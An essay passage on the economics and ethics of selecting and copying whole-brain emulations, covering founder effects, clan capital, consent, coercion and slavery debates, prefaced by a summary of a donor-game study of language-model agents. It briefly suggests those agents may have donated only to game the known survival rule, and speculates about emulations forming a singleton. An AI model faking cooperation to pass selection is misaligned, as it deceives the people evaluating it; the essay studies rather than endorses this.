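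Reputation also required fairly detailed information. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain of past donations from three steps to one, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. Longer chains may help because refusing to give to a selfish agent looks selfish unless observers know how that agent behaved. Clans that hoped to benefit from a good reputation might need similar records.

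In another version of the game, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to take away twice as much. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and more of their runs improved than without this option. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have shifted strategies in a consistent direction, regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes say that testing this would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed population. Selection also acted on written advice and left the underlying model unchanged. The nearest equivalent for emulations would be an office where every worker is a copy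 of the same person and only the staff handbook evolves.

### How far do these results apply to emulations?

Exact copying should make selection within a clan more reliable than it was in the computer experiments. Each of a robot's 33 genes had about a 4% chance of mutating in each generation, so on average more than one changed. Waibel and colleagues think such mutations explain why some robots stayed selfish even when selection favored sharing.

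But mutation also gave the digital organisms the generosity they started without, which exact copying can't do. Muir's hens are a better guide, since six generations of breeding probably worked mostly with differences already present in the founding flock. Their rapid improvement gives modest support to Bostrom's remark that an owner could get quite far by selecting from the existing human range, but hens that leave one another alone may be much more common than people who would give away their whole surplus.

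Selection by group performance should also work for emulations. A firm can measure a team's total output more easily than each member's effect on the others. If a team performs well, the firm can copy the whole team, whereas a breeder can't copy a cage of hens.

Human motives are harder to compare, because one output of a tiny network controlled the robots' sharing. A person who would gladly give a copy an hour of running time might resent an owner who profited from the gift, or might give for a while and then ask for a vote in the firm.

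People can also work out what the selector wants and fake it. Muir's hens couldn't stop pecking until he had chosen the breeding stock and then start again. The language-model agents knew that the richest half would survive, and they were told to finish with as many units as possible. Their donations may have been a way to get rich, and the game gives no reason to expect them to keep donating if reputation stopped mattering.

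Ownership is the largest difference. Among the robots and digital organisms, generosity spread when it benefited others likely to share the trait. Gifts to an owner spread generosity only if the owner responds by copying the givers. Muir did something similar when he kept the families of hens that produced the most eggs, but the hens had no legal right to their eggs and no say in whether he bred them.

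## How much would depend on the starting conditions?

Exact copying adds no new traits, so the first people scanned, the founders of the population, would matter far more than the first employees of an ordinary industry.

### How many founders would there be?

Suppose one person in 100 would be a giver, and technicians scan 100 people at random. The chance that the group contains no givers is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 people, it is about 0.004%. Biologists call this kind of accident a founder effect. A small group that starts a new population carries only some of the old one's variety, so its descendants differ from the old population purely by chance.

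| Random founders | Chance of missing a 1-in-10 trait | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 trait | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.005% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a trait, a group needs about as many people as three divided by the trait's frequency. That means about 300 people for a trait found in one person in 100, and 3,000 for one found in one in 1,000.

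The number of founders overstates the variety among emulations if some clans grow much larger than others. Suppose 300 of 1,000 founders would happily work without holidays. If all the clans are the same size, 30% of emulations have this attitude. But if one clan supplies half of all emulations and the other 999 share the rest equally, the figure is about 65% if the large clan's founder was one of the 300, and about 15% if not. In this second case, the effective number of founders, a statistical measure equal to 1 divided by the sum of the clans' squared shares, is about four.

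### Which people does Hanson expect?

Hanson expects most emulations to descend from very few people, because the best workers can fill almost any number of jobs. On The Jim Rutt Show, he spoke of the few hundred most productive humans. In the chapter summaries he published for his book, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Each would go by a single name, such as "John", and the big clans would know one another well and discriminate against rarer ones. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, he thinks a few hundred to a thousand scanned brains would provide all the variation the economy needed.

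How much the market could select would depend on the number of founders as well as the number of winners. If technicians scan only 1,000 people, and 1,000 clans then earn most of the wages, nearly all the selection happened before the scans. If those 1,000 clans come from a million founders, there were 1,000 candidates for every place. Hanson's wage forecast suggests that competition would begin with a small pool. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of an emulation's running costs by the time there are 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. If those 1,000 people were chosen at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had a trait found in one person in 1,000.

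Hanson compares the likely founders to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects emulations to tend to be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted and agreeable, besides being conscientious and emotionally stable. He also expects them to tend to be married and religious and to rise early. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, and he expects age to make them more trusting and less inclined to lie or commit crimes. Some of these traits may go with generosity, but it is not obvious that people like billionaires and heads of state would agree to work and hand back their pay.

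Caplan objected that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory answers that. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that they both expect a competitive economy to seek the most productive combination of people, training and mental adjustments. He therefore took the most productive people alive today as the best evidence, and said that none of those he knows resembles the "robot-like" worker Caplan has in mind. In another reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, he pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He allows that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are and still be recognisably human.

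Hanson has the better evidence about productivity. But an owner cares about profit, and today's top performers can demand much of the value they produce and leave if they don't get it. Their careers are weak evidence about who would be most profitable to an owner who could stop them from leaving.

A reader who reviewed Hanson's book on the website Hardcover objected that if most emulations descend from a few hundred people, those people's peculiarities may matter more than any general tendency of productive people. The arithmetic only partly supports this. With 300 clans of equal size, luck would typically move the average of a trait by about 0.06 standard deviations. If a few clans dominated, so that the effective number was four, luck would typically move it by half a standard deviation. Hanson's method would predict a shift of 0.6 standard deviations in a trait that correlates with productivity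 at 0.2, if the founders are three standard deviations above average in productivity. His predicted averages are therefore fairly reliable if the clans are numerous and similar in size, but not if a handful do most of the work.

### Who would accept a scan that kills?

The table of missing traits assumes technicians pick people at random, which they almost certainly wouldn't do. Suppose again that one person in 100 is a giver. If one in 1,000 givers and one in 10,000 non-givers would volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain, about 9% of the volunteers are givers. The chance that a random 100 volunteers include no giver is then only 0.007%. If givers are instead ten times less willing than other people, that chance rises to 90%. A difference in willingness that nobody has measured could therefore matter more than the size of the pool.

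Some people already give a kidney to a stranger, so a few altruists might accept a much greater sacrifice for a project they believed in. Others might refuse because they had children or patients who depended on them.

The volunteers' views about copying are easier to guess. People are more likely to accept a destructive scan if they think they will survive it as an emulation. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. If the first emulations came mainly from people who think the traveller survives, they would probably be unusually relaxed about making copies and ending them. This founder effect would favour the short-lived workers that both Shulman and Hanson describe, but it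 wouldn't make anyone more willing to give money to an owner.

Hanson also cites destructive scanning to argue against Caplan's prediction that emulations would be docile slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that the first people scanned either regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or are killed against their will. A star surgeon at the peak of her career would need very good terms to agree to die. The argument is weaker for people who are already dying, since they give up less, and weaker still for people who are already dead.

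If scanning were harmless, busy and contented people could take part, so the founders would be less unusual. The originals would also still be alive to notice how others treated their copies, and might sue if the copies were mistreated.

### Who would pay for the first scans?

The law might restrict who could be emulated before any employer did. In *Will young ems be created?* (Bayesian Investor, 2016), Peter McCluskey expects nearly every country to treat destructively scanning a healthy person as murder, at least at first. He considers several ways around this, and each leads to different founders.

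One option is to scan people who are legally dead. Cryonics organisations preserve their customers' bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. These customers chose preservation because they wanted to live longer, so they were not selected for their ability as workers. Very few are young, and the young may matter most. McCluskey expects people who become emulations as children to adapt better and so be more productive. In 2016 the American organisation Alcor seemed to have preserved only one person under 21. A few parents' decisions could therefore have a huge effect on which personalities became common.

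Wealthy people might instead pay for their own scans. McCluskey thinks there would be little political opposition, since few people would worry about someone exploiting copies of Bill Gates. These founders would probably own their templates and the hardware they ran on. They would have no employer to give anything back to, and would be more likely to hire other emulations than to work for an investor.

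If corporations paid for scans because they wanted workers, voters would notice the threat to their wages, and McCluskey expects most large countries to stop the scans. A small country such as Liberia or Panama might then accept corporate money to allow them, perhaps on ships under its flag, with rules that kept its own citizens out. This case best fits Bostrom's compliant workers, because the buyer wants labour and would choose people who suited the work. But the buyer could choose only among people willing to travel to a ship and die there.

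McCluskey gives most of his scenarios roughly 50% odds, and they could happen together. He admits these are guesses, but they make it hard to believe that the first founders would simply be the world's thousand best workers.

### Who could authorise copies?

If each emulation had to approve its own copying, two equally productive founders might leave very different numbers of descendants. Suppose that every running emulation receives one job offer a week and makes one copy for each offer it accepts. One founder and its descendants accept 90% of offers, while the other founder and its descendants accept 45%. The first clan then multiplies by 1.9 each week and the second by 1.45, so after ten weeks the first is about 15 times as large. If owners could copy emulations without asking, the two clans would stay equal in size until an owner came to prefer one of them. Selection would therefore favor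 minds that readily agree to copying under a consent rule, and whatever traits owners wanted under owner control.

A founder could also let everybody make copies. Hanson expects some emulations to do this, although most will fear that whoever steals or borrows a copy could torture or enslave it. A free template would have an advantage over an equally good one with a licence fee. If upkeep is $5 an hour and the fee is 50 cents, the free one saves employers 9%. This advantage could spread generosity, but it would spread recklessness about one's copies just as well.

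Caplan expects human owners to control the first copies and to keep that control. In his post, he compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility and sees little reason to fear an organised rebellion. McCluskey replied in the comments that close human control would make a firm too slow to compete with one whose emulated managers had more discretion, and that he couldn't see what would stop emulations from founding their own companies. If McCluskey is right, competition would gradually shift the authority to copy to emulations, even without a revolt.

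### Who would own the capital?

When wages just cover upkeep, a clan can grow richer only from its property. Bostrom describes a simple model, without figures, in which clans start with different amounts of property and each follows its own policy on saving and reproduction.

Suppose that three clans of ten members each start with $1 million. Each clan's income is a 10% annual return on its capital, and each member costs $1,000 a year to run. The first clan spends all its income and a tenth of its capital every year. The second and third reinvest half their income. The second makes as many copies as the other half can support, so it reaches 50 members almost at once and keeps growing as its capital grows. The third adds only 2% to its numbers each year.

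| Clan | Capital after 20 years | Members | Yearly spending per member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spenders | $0.12 million | 10 | $2,400 |
| Savers who copy freely | $2.65 million | 133 | $1,000 |
| Savers who limit their numbers | $2.65 million | 15 | $8,900 |

The spenders are comfortable at first, at $20,000 each, but by the twenty-ninth year they can't cover their upkeep. In Bostrom's account they then join the workers who own nothing, or die if their labour can't support them. The population of the clan that copies freely can eventually grow only as fast as its resources.

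Now suppose that a government pools what the two saving clans spend and divides it equally among their members. Everyone gets about $1,800, so the clan that copies freely can afford more members, and it adds them until each share is back to $1,000. That clan then has about 250 members. The other, which limited its copying, still has only 15, and their income has fallen by eight-ninths. In Bostrom's limiting case, everyone is equally poor, with only a subsistence income.

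*Superintelligence 17*, a post from the LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the remedy as requiring parents to endow their offspring with their own money. A participant noted that if governments continually take from groups that limit their numbers, they help to create an enormous, poor population. This is awkward for people who dislike that outcome but want to help those without capital. The problem arises because each new copy gets a fresh claim. A single payment to the emulations already running would not reward further copying.

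Starting wealth matters less in this model than the savings rate. A clan that reinvests 90% of its income grows by 9% a year, while one that reinvests half grows by 5%. The first can therefore start with a tenth of the second's capital and catch up in 62 years. In an economy where fully reinvested capital doubled every month, catching up would take about eight months. Bostrom expects the clans with the highest savings rates to dominate in the long run, and describes them as "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". The notes in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* similarly predict that, among families of biological clones, patient and cohesive clans would keep investing in the next generation while short-sighted ones died out.

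Biological humans would own nearly everything at the start, and how long this lasted would affect whose preferences guided copying. Caplan thinks emulations would never own anything. Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly. Bostrom suggests it might fall because an investor who is both skilled and wealthy can earn more than one who is only wealthy, and humans would be less skilled than the machines. As the human share shrank, a trait that appealed to human investors would lose value unless emulated investors liked it too.

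### How long would a head start last?

An early lead is hard to overcome while everyone can get cheap hardware. If the first clan doubles every month and an equally good rival starts six months later, the first will be 64 times as large for as long as both grow at the same rate. A rival that doubled 1.1 times a month would need five years to catch up.

The older clan's lead matters much less once wages have fallen to upkeep, because a slightly better newcomer could then outbid it for hardware, as Shulman expects superorganisms to do. If an hour of work costs the newcomer $5 and the older clan $5.25, then at a wage of $5 an hour the older clan loses 25 cents for every hour a copy works, however many copies it has. With $1 million in savings, it could run 1,000 copies around the clock for about five and a half months before its money ran out.

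Familiarity might protect the early clans for longer. Employers would know how a "John" behaves under pressure and what his training costs, but they wouldn't yet know a newcomer's defects. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, predicts that the top few clans' share of jobs and capital will slowly increase. Further mental adjustments, random changes in clans' wealth, and experience of which clans suit which jobs should all contribute. The adjustments and experience would favour good workers, but the random changes in wealth could make an unremarkable founder's character common.

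### Would the first emulations' traits survive?

Individual emulations would not stay at the top for long, since their minds would grow inflexible with age. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that a typical one would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human and live through a subjective century, roughly its whole career, in about a month. But a stored template doesn't age. Its owner could keep copies in several places, compare them for errors, and restart the same mind centuries later in subjective time. In that sense, an emulation's values could outlast those of any human institution.

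But an old template's skills would be outdated. If its owner retrains it 100 times, and each round makes it 1% more productive but has a 1% chance of destroying its generosity, it ends up 2.7 times as productive, with a 37% chance of still being generous. The original is certainly still generous but can no longer pay for its hardware. If the owner tests for lost generosity after each round, detects nine in ten losses, and goes back to the previous version each time, the chance that the retrained template stays generous rises to about 90%.

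In the Econlib critique, Caplan used the same kind of compounding against Hanson's hope that emulations would respect human property. He estimated that a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each generation of emulations would add up to about 40% over one human year, which implies about 100 generations a year. This reasoning also applies to any early arrangement that depends on successive generations' goodwill, including a founder's instructions about how to use the template.

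New founders would also dilute the influence of the old ones. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of younger people who learn better. He thinks the whole era might last only a year or two. If newer clans took 1% of the early clans' remaining jobs each month, the early clans would still have 79% after two years. At 10% a month, they would have 8%. Bostrom also expects the era to be brief, because emulated researchers would soon design artificial minds far better than themselves. The founders' traits would then survive only if those minds had been built to share them.

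A trait can persist even if the founders' clans disappear. If owners profit from givers, they will look for givers among the newcomers too, so the second thousand clans will resemble the first in that respect. An early abundance of givers is an accident if giving brings no advantage, and new scans will then move the population closer to the new founders' traits. First choices should have the most lasting effect where a trait helps only once it is common, as may have been true of the language-model agents that depended on reputation, or where the first group gains enough power to set the rules for everyone after it.

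Shulman had the second possibility in mind when he suggested making early emulations more benevolent through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He worried that competition would force groups to adopt changes that raised output but risked insanity or a change in values, and that the population might become quite inhuman before anyone could stop it. Benevolent early emulations might form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, while they still cared about human beings. Bostrom's investors would look for a different trait, and an emulation devoted to humanity might refuse to enrich its owner.

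Shulman's advice would be hardest to follow when the first emulations appeared, which is also when it would matter most. In *Variations*, the first emulations run at about human speed, so three subjective months of testing would take three calendar months, compared with just over two hours at 1,000 times human speed. In an economy that doubled every two weeks, a rival that skipped the test could grow about 90-fold in those three months. A group could test carefully without falling behind only if its lead was longer than its tests, or if growth was still slow when the first emulations appeared.

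## What would consent to copying and selection be worth?

A group that copies and deletes emulations to find a good template will probably say that everyone involved agreed to it. The value of that agreement depends on who gave it, what they knew, and what would have happened if they had refused.

### Who would have to agree?

Suppose an employer wants to run copies of a contract lawyer. Someone could ask for her agreement before the scan, which may destroy her brain, or start up her template before making each new copy and ask whether it accepts that copy's job. Once a copy is running, it could say whether it wants to carry on.

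When the lawyer agrees to the scan, she has to accept uses of her mind that nobody has thought of yet, and she may be unable to withdraw later because other people could hold the file. Hanson (1994) warns in *If Uploads Come First* that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. People in cryonic storage can't be asked for consent, so he suggests that they leave explicit permission for their own emulation. That permission might have to cover a job market that appears decades after they sign.

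In Hanson's later book, an emulation considering an offer to be copied can find out about the copy's job, location and friends. It should be ready to take any of the roles, because it will learn only after the copying whether it keeps the old life or starts the new one.

Only the running copy knows what the job is like, but it may also have the least power to refuse, since by then it needs hardware that somebody else owns.

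### Does remembering a promise make it binding?

If a template accepts the terms of a copy's life in advance, as Hanson proposes on Overcoming Bias, the copy starts out remembering the offer, the doubts and the decision. Children never get such a chance, and a reader in another Overcoming Bias discussion concluded that copying is easier to justify than having a baby, because the new person is already an adult and remembers agreeing moments earlier. Hanson also expects emulations who can veto copies to feel more strongly that their existence is their own.

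A critic in the same discussion replied that the original had consented "to being copied, not to become a copy". That objection is too hasty if the template knew it might wake up as either the original or the copy. Still, remembering a promise doesn't settle how far other people may enforce it. English and American courts may award damages against a singer who breaks her contract, but they generally won't order her to sing. By that standard, a copy that remembers accepting a loan for its hardware might owe the money, but its employer couldn't force it to keep working.

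The terms may also be easier for a template to accept than for its copy to live with. A template that has just returned from a holiday can happily agree to 1,000 hours of checking contracts, but its copy will be less happy with the arrangement by the 900th hour.

### What if the original doesn't care?

A participant in *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to almost anything on a copy's behalf. If the copy is someone else, the egoist has accepted terms for another person, whose rights he can't normally waive. If the copy is the egoist himself, he will be the one doing the work, so he has good reason to insist on good terms. The critic on Overcoming Bias imagined an original who stays on a luxurious island while his copy becomes an "enslaved drone". That original either had no right to consent or made a terrible bargain.

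The egoist could point out that parents also create people without asking them. But parents' authority comes with duties. As the critic noted, society makes parents look after their children or hand them over to someone who will. A hospital shouldn't accept consent from a guardian who openly doesn't care what happens to the child. So the comparison with parents supports copying by people who care about their copies, and counts against copying by indifferent volunteers, who would be the easiest to recruit.

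A lottery could give even an egoist a reason to care what happens to his copies. Suppose ten copies start from one template, and a draw after the copying sends one to the island and nine to work. The template has no reason to think he will be the one on the island, and if he dismisses the nine workers as other people, he has to dismiss the islander too. The lottery doesn't give him that reason if the original keeps running and stays on the island whatever happens.

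### Is the copy the same person?

The dilemma assumes that a copy either is the original or isn't. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity matters less than people think. Suppose a person divides into two, and each resulting person has all her memories and intentions. They can't both be her, since there are two of them, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet the division seems much better than death, because if only one of them had existed, most people would say that she had survived. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, meaning that memories, intentions and character carry on. A person can be connected in this way to several successors, and to varying degrees.

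Philosophers remain divided over simpler cases, such as the machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy elsewhere. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers at 99 departments. On the traveller's case, 36.2% favoured survival and 31.1% favoured death, according to figures a reader quoted on the website Christ and Pop Culture. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers), which questioned 1,785 philosophers, also asked about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, and roughly twice as many favoured death as survival.

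These answers affect what volunteers are agreeing to, even if they all sign the same employer's form. Someone who thinks uploading is death, and accepts a destructive scan anyway, has agreed to die so that somebody else can exist, while someone who expects to survive has agreed to something more like a risky operation and a change of career. Neither survey question covers an original who lives on beside a hundred copies, which is the case that matters most for selection.

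Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Such a person could perhaps consent once on behalf of all of them. But there would still be a reason to ask each instance, because, unlike a copy of a book, each might suffer separately.

Parfit's view makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. A new copy is about as closely connected to its template as the template would be to itself the next morning. The template therefore has nearly as much authority over the copy's first day as over its own next day, and nearly as much reason to bargain on the copy's behalf. After the copy has spent ten years in a different job, the connection is weaker, and so are the template's authority and its reason to bargain. The template's consent is therefore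 worth most for short-lived copies. Even for them, consent wouldn't make bad terms acceptable, since Parfit also thought we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

### Is it coercion if the alternative is deletion?

A copy that refuses its job may have no other way to pay for the hardware it runs on. If people accepted experiments on their minds to avoid starving, as the same participant in *Superintelligence 18* expected, their consent would show only that they preferred the experiments to starvation.

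The readers on Overcoming Bias disagreed about whether such a choice is free. The critic saw no practical difference between being shot for quitting a job and starving after quitting. His opponent answered that a worker without money can look for another job, ask for charity or choose a painless death. The opponent also distinguished poverty, which means having fewer resources, from slavery, which takes away a person's rights.

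A common test for coercion compares a proposal with what would have happened without it. A robber who demands your money or your life is coercing you, because you end up worse off than if you had never met. By this test, an employer who offers a poor job to an emulation that is running out of money isn't coercing it, because the offer leaves it slightly better off. Banning the offer would remove the emulation's best option.

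An owner who starts a copy and then tells it to work or be deleted has himself created the need he offers to meet, like a boatman who takes a passenger out to sea and then names a price for the trip back. He can't justify this by saying that the copy would otherwise never have existed. Children wouldn't exist without their parents either, and we don't let parents demand work in exchange for food.

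A copy's contract might need review even if nobody forced the copy to accept it. Under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a court may change a rescue contract that a captain accepted under the influence of danger, if its terms are unfair. The rescuer still gets paid, but can't charge whatever the captain would agree to while the ship was sinking. Courts could treat an emulation's contract the same way.

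Slow running could also reduce the pressure. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson points out that emulations who fall on hard times could run more slowly and stay free. If upkeep is $60 an hour at normal speed, a copy running at a thousandth of that speed would cost six cents an hour, or about $526 a year, and would experience less than nine hours in that year. Hanson notes that instability in the emulated world would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live. Still, most people would find it much easier to refuse a job if the penalty were slowing down.

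A template can decide whether to approve a new copy without being under pressure. The copy doesn't exist yet, so nobody can threaten to delete it, and a template that declines can carry on as before. But an owner could apply pressure by making the template's running time depend on its answer.

### What can we learn from a yes that someone selected for?

Consent gives permission, but it is also evidence about what was agreed to. If someone accepts a job she could have refused, the job is probably tolerable. Hanson reasoned this way in 1994 when he argued that a fall in wealth per copy would not be bad from the emulations' own point of view, because their choice to make copies would show that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one.

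Consent is evidence of good terms only if the emulations would have refused worse ones. Yet in the same essay Hanson expects investors to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If an owner chooses templates because they accept good and bad terms alike, their consent is no evidence that the terms are good.

This could happen without anyone planning it. In a simple model, an offer is bad if most copies made on its terms come to wish that the template had refused, and half of all offers are bad. Careful emulations accept 90% of good offers and 10% of bad ones, while one emulation in 100 accepts everything. Each emulation gets one offer per round and makes a copy whenever it accepts. If all copies keep running, careful emulations multiply by 1.5 each round, while those that accept everything double.

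| Rounds of copying | Share who accept everything | Chance that an accepted offer is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 89% |
| 10 | 15% | 79% |
| 20 | 76% | 55% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% |

After 30 rounds, an observer could do no better than chance at guessing whether an accepted offer was good, even though every copy in the example had its template's consent. A veto also does little to protect other people's copies. Hanson's contract lawyers keep making copies until wages are close to the lowest that any of them will accept, so a lawyer who insists on more can protect only her own copies.

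Owners could also select the moment when a template agrees. Suppose a template would accept an unattractive job only one time in 100, depending on chance and on how the recruiter words the offer. A recruiter who can restart it from the same saved state has a 63% chance of getting at least one yes in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. The copy that goes to work remembers only the conversation in which it agreed.

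### Is a selected preference any less one's own?

An owner could reply that nobody chooses where their preferences come from. A nurse may love night shifts because of her genes or upbringing, but the preference is hers, and a hospital that hires her for it doesn't wrong her. Unlike brainwashing, selection doesn't change anyone's mind. The emulation that accepts everything was like that before anyone copied it. Philosophers sometimes worry about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but a selected template may never have lowered its hopes.

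The owner is right about whose preference it is, but this doesn't restore the lost evidence. Suppose a company always hires the same arbitrator because she always decides in its favour. Her opinions may be sincere and her rulings valid, but customers who lose have no reason to think they deserved to. Similarly, a template's consent may be real permission but no evidence of how its copies will fare. Some emulations would love work that most people hate, so terms that look bad might suit them. We would have to follow the copies to find out, since a template that accepts everything would accept the terms whether or not they suited its copies.

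The owner's reply is weaker for minds that someone has altered. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions drugs or even torture, combined with repeated experiments from identical starting points, as ways to make values evolve faster. He doesn't advocate them, and suspects ordinary human values are varied enough to make them unnecessary. An emulation that wants to work because of such treatment has much stronger grounds for complaint than one that always wanted to.

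### Would anyone ask for consent?

Caplan thinks owners would mostly not need their emulations' consent. In his July 2016 reply to Hanson, he argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, because our empathy exists mainly to encourage cooperation among humans, and that the law would reflect this attitude. Owners would then be free to do whatever was most profitable, and Caplan thinks the only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves is poor information about their abilities.

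Caplan's argument about information starts from what an owner loses by punishing people for missing targets they can't reach. An owner who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of them. Caplan says on Econlib that this is why slave owners often added rewards, such as cash or better treatment. An owner of emulations could instead run trial copies, learn what the worker can do, and threaten every later copy with pain for doing less. Hanson objected that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit.

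Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He contrasts full control, in which owners use pain to force specific actions, with mixed control, in which slaves decide many details, rarely suffer pain and keep some of what they earn. Mixed control was more common in complex jobs and where slaves could easily escape or commit sabotage. He expects most emulations to do complex jobs, which would make full control inefficient. Low wages would also leave little for owners to steal. A commenter on the review added that even a slight preference among buyers for the products of free labour could then make slavery unprofitable.

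Some of the history in this review is unreliable. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of its statements wrong and others contestable, starting with the passage on how common slavery was. Hanson puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among some twelve million people in the slave states, which is about a third. Hanson also revised his view of what owners used pain for. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, on Overcoming Bias, he says a book on slavery gave him the impression that owners mostly did not use threats of pain to make slaves work harder. This is a problem for both men's arguments, because owners who hurt people for other reasons might continue even where it reduced their profits.

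Hanson is more convincing than Caplan about skilled work. Trials can show how fast a copy checks a standard contract, but a lawyer's results also depend on the cases she gets. A copy that always works as hard as it can but misses its target through bad luck one day in 20 would be punished unfairly 12 or 13 times in a year of 250 working days. It would soon learn to avoid difficult cases. Caplan is more convincing about the law, because profit alone wouldn't stop owners from enslaving emulations in jobs where full control is profitable. Hanson accepts that some such jobs would probably exist if the law allowed slavery, and that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay as they are. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he says the deeper disagreement is about whether competition tends to turn workers into docile slaves unless strong moral feelings prevent it.

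On Econlib, Caplan expects owners to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. That fits badly with his prediction that owners would use threats, because such people would hardly need them. Mark Bahner, commenting on Caplan's July post, argued that nobody can enjoy slavery, because servitude that someone enjoys isn't involuntary. By that definition, owners could reduce the number of slaves just by selecting more willing workers, without improving the work.

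None of this troubles Caplan, who doubts that emulations would be conscious and thinks they would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". If so, their consent has no moral importance either. But if he is wrong, the future he forecasts would contain enormous suffering that most people would fail to notice.

### Which safeguards would help?

If the law protected emulations, a right to exit would be the best protection against duress. A copy without savings would need hardware to run on as well as permission to leave, so the law might require an employer to deposit $526, the cost of running the copy slowly for a year, before starting it. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, but that wouldn't help a copy whose employer is threatening to delete it.

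Copies might need protection from their own clan too. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested treating each clan as a single legal person that could govern itself however it liked, even as a dictatorship, because its members had made their choices before they split. Another participant asked whether a copy could appeal if its original had arranged for one copy to suffer and another to benefit. It should be able to, because either it is a different person from the original and never agreed to the arrangement, or it is the same person and now knows what the arrangement is like.

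Asking for consent again would help with long-lived copies, whose connection to the template weakens as they gain experience. After a month, a copy knows the job it is agreeing to. Daily resets would defeat this safeguard, because a firm that restarts a copy every morning could collect 3,650 agreements in ten years from a mind that never remembers a previous day's work. To restore the safeguard, someone outside the firm would have to record what earlier copies said at the end of the day and show it to each new copy before it agreed.

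Emulations that accept everything would rarely use a right to leave, and would renew their consent on any terms. They would need an independent advocate to judge the terms for them. The advocate could put the same offer to 20 unselected emulations. If these were as careful as the ones in the earlier example, about 18 would accept a good offer and about two a bad one. The advocate could also control access to the template and count its refusals, so that a recruiter couldn't restart it 300 times and report only the one yes. This would protect people who had agreed to a scan decades earlier, because no copy could start without a new agreement.

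The advocate couldn't be another copy of the worker, who would be just as willing to take the job, or someone the employer had picked for being agreeable. Even a good advocate would sometimes object to a job that most people would hate but this emulation would love. If the advocate could delay contracts but not forbid them, the emulation would have time to hear the objections and could still take the job.

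## Would it be wrong to select minds for service or generosity?

An owner who selects emulations chooses some to copy, usually deletes others, and may set out to create a workforce that is glad to serve. Each act needs to be judged separately, because choosing could be harmless even if deleting is killing. A template's consent wouldn't settle whether the owner did anything wrong, even if an independent advocate confirmed that the template understood its contract and could have refused it. That consent doesn't cover the rivals that failed the owner's tests, and the copies that passed may be happy with terms that nobody should offer them.

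### Would emulations matter morally?

Some people think nobody can wrong an emulation. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and some philosophers believe consciousness requires biology. But *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that an artificial being deserves similar consideration to a human being if the two don't differ in any morally relevant way. A faithful emulation would remember its childhood, make plans and worry about its children, so a doubter has to explain why it matters that the emulation runs on computer chips.

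Even someone who doubts that emulations have interests comparable to a person's has reason to be careful. Bradley and Saad (*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, 2025) think that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to give a human-like emulation less than a 1% chance of having such interests. Suppose an owner trains 1,000 copies of one lawyer, keeps the best as a template and deletes the other 999. If deleting a being with such interests is as bad as killing a person, even a 1% chance that each copy has them makes the expected harm equal to about ten deaths.

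In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) recommend not creating beings whose moral status is unclear. Treating such beings as equals could mean letting five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, while treating them as less than equals could mean keeping slaves. Following this advice would probably mean making no emulations until their moral status was clearer. An industry that expects to profit from emulations is unlikely to wait, so we should ask how it ought to behave if they matter as much as we do.

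### Is it wrong to choose whom to copy?

An owner can choose not to copy an emulation without taking anything away from it. If a hospital copies one emulated nurse and not another, and both keep their jobs, the second nurse has lost nothing she had before.

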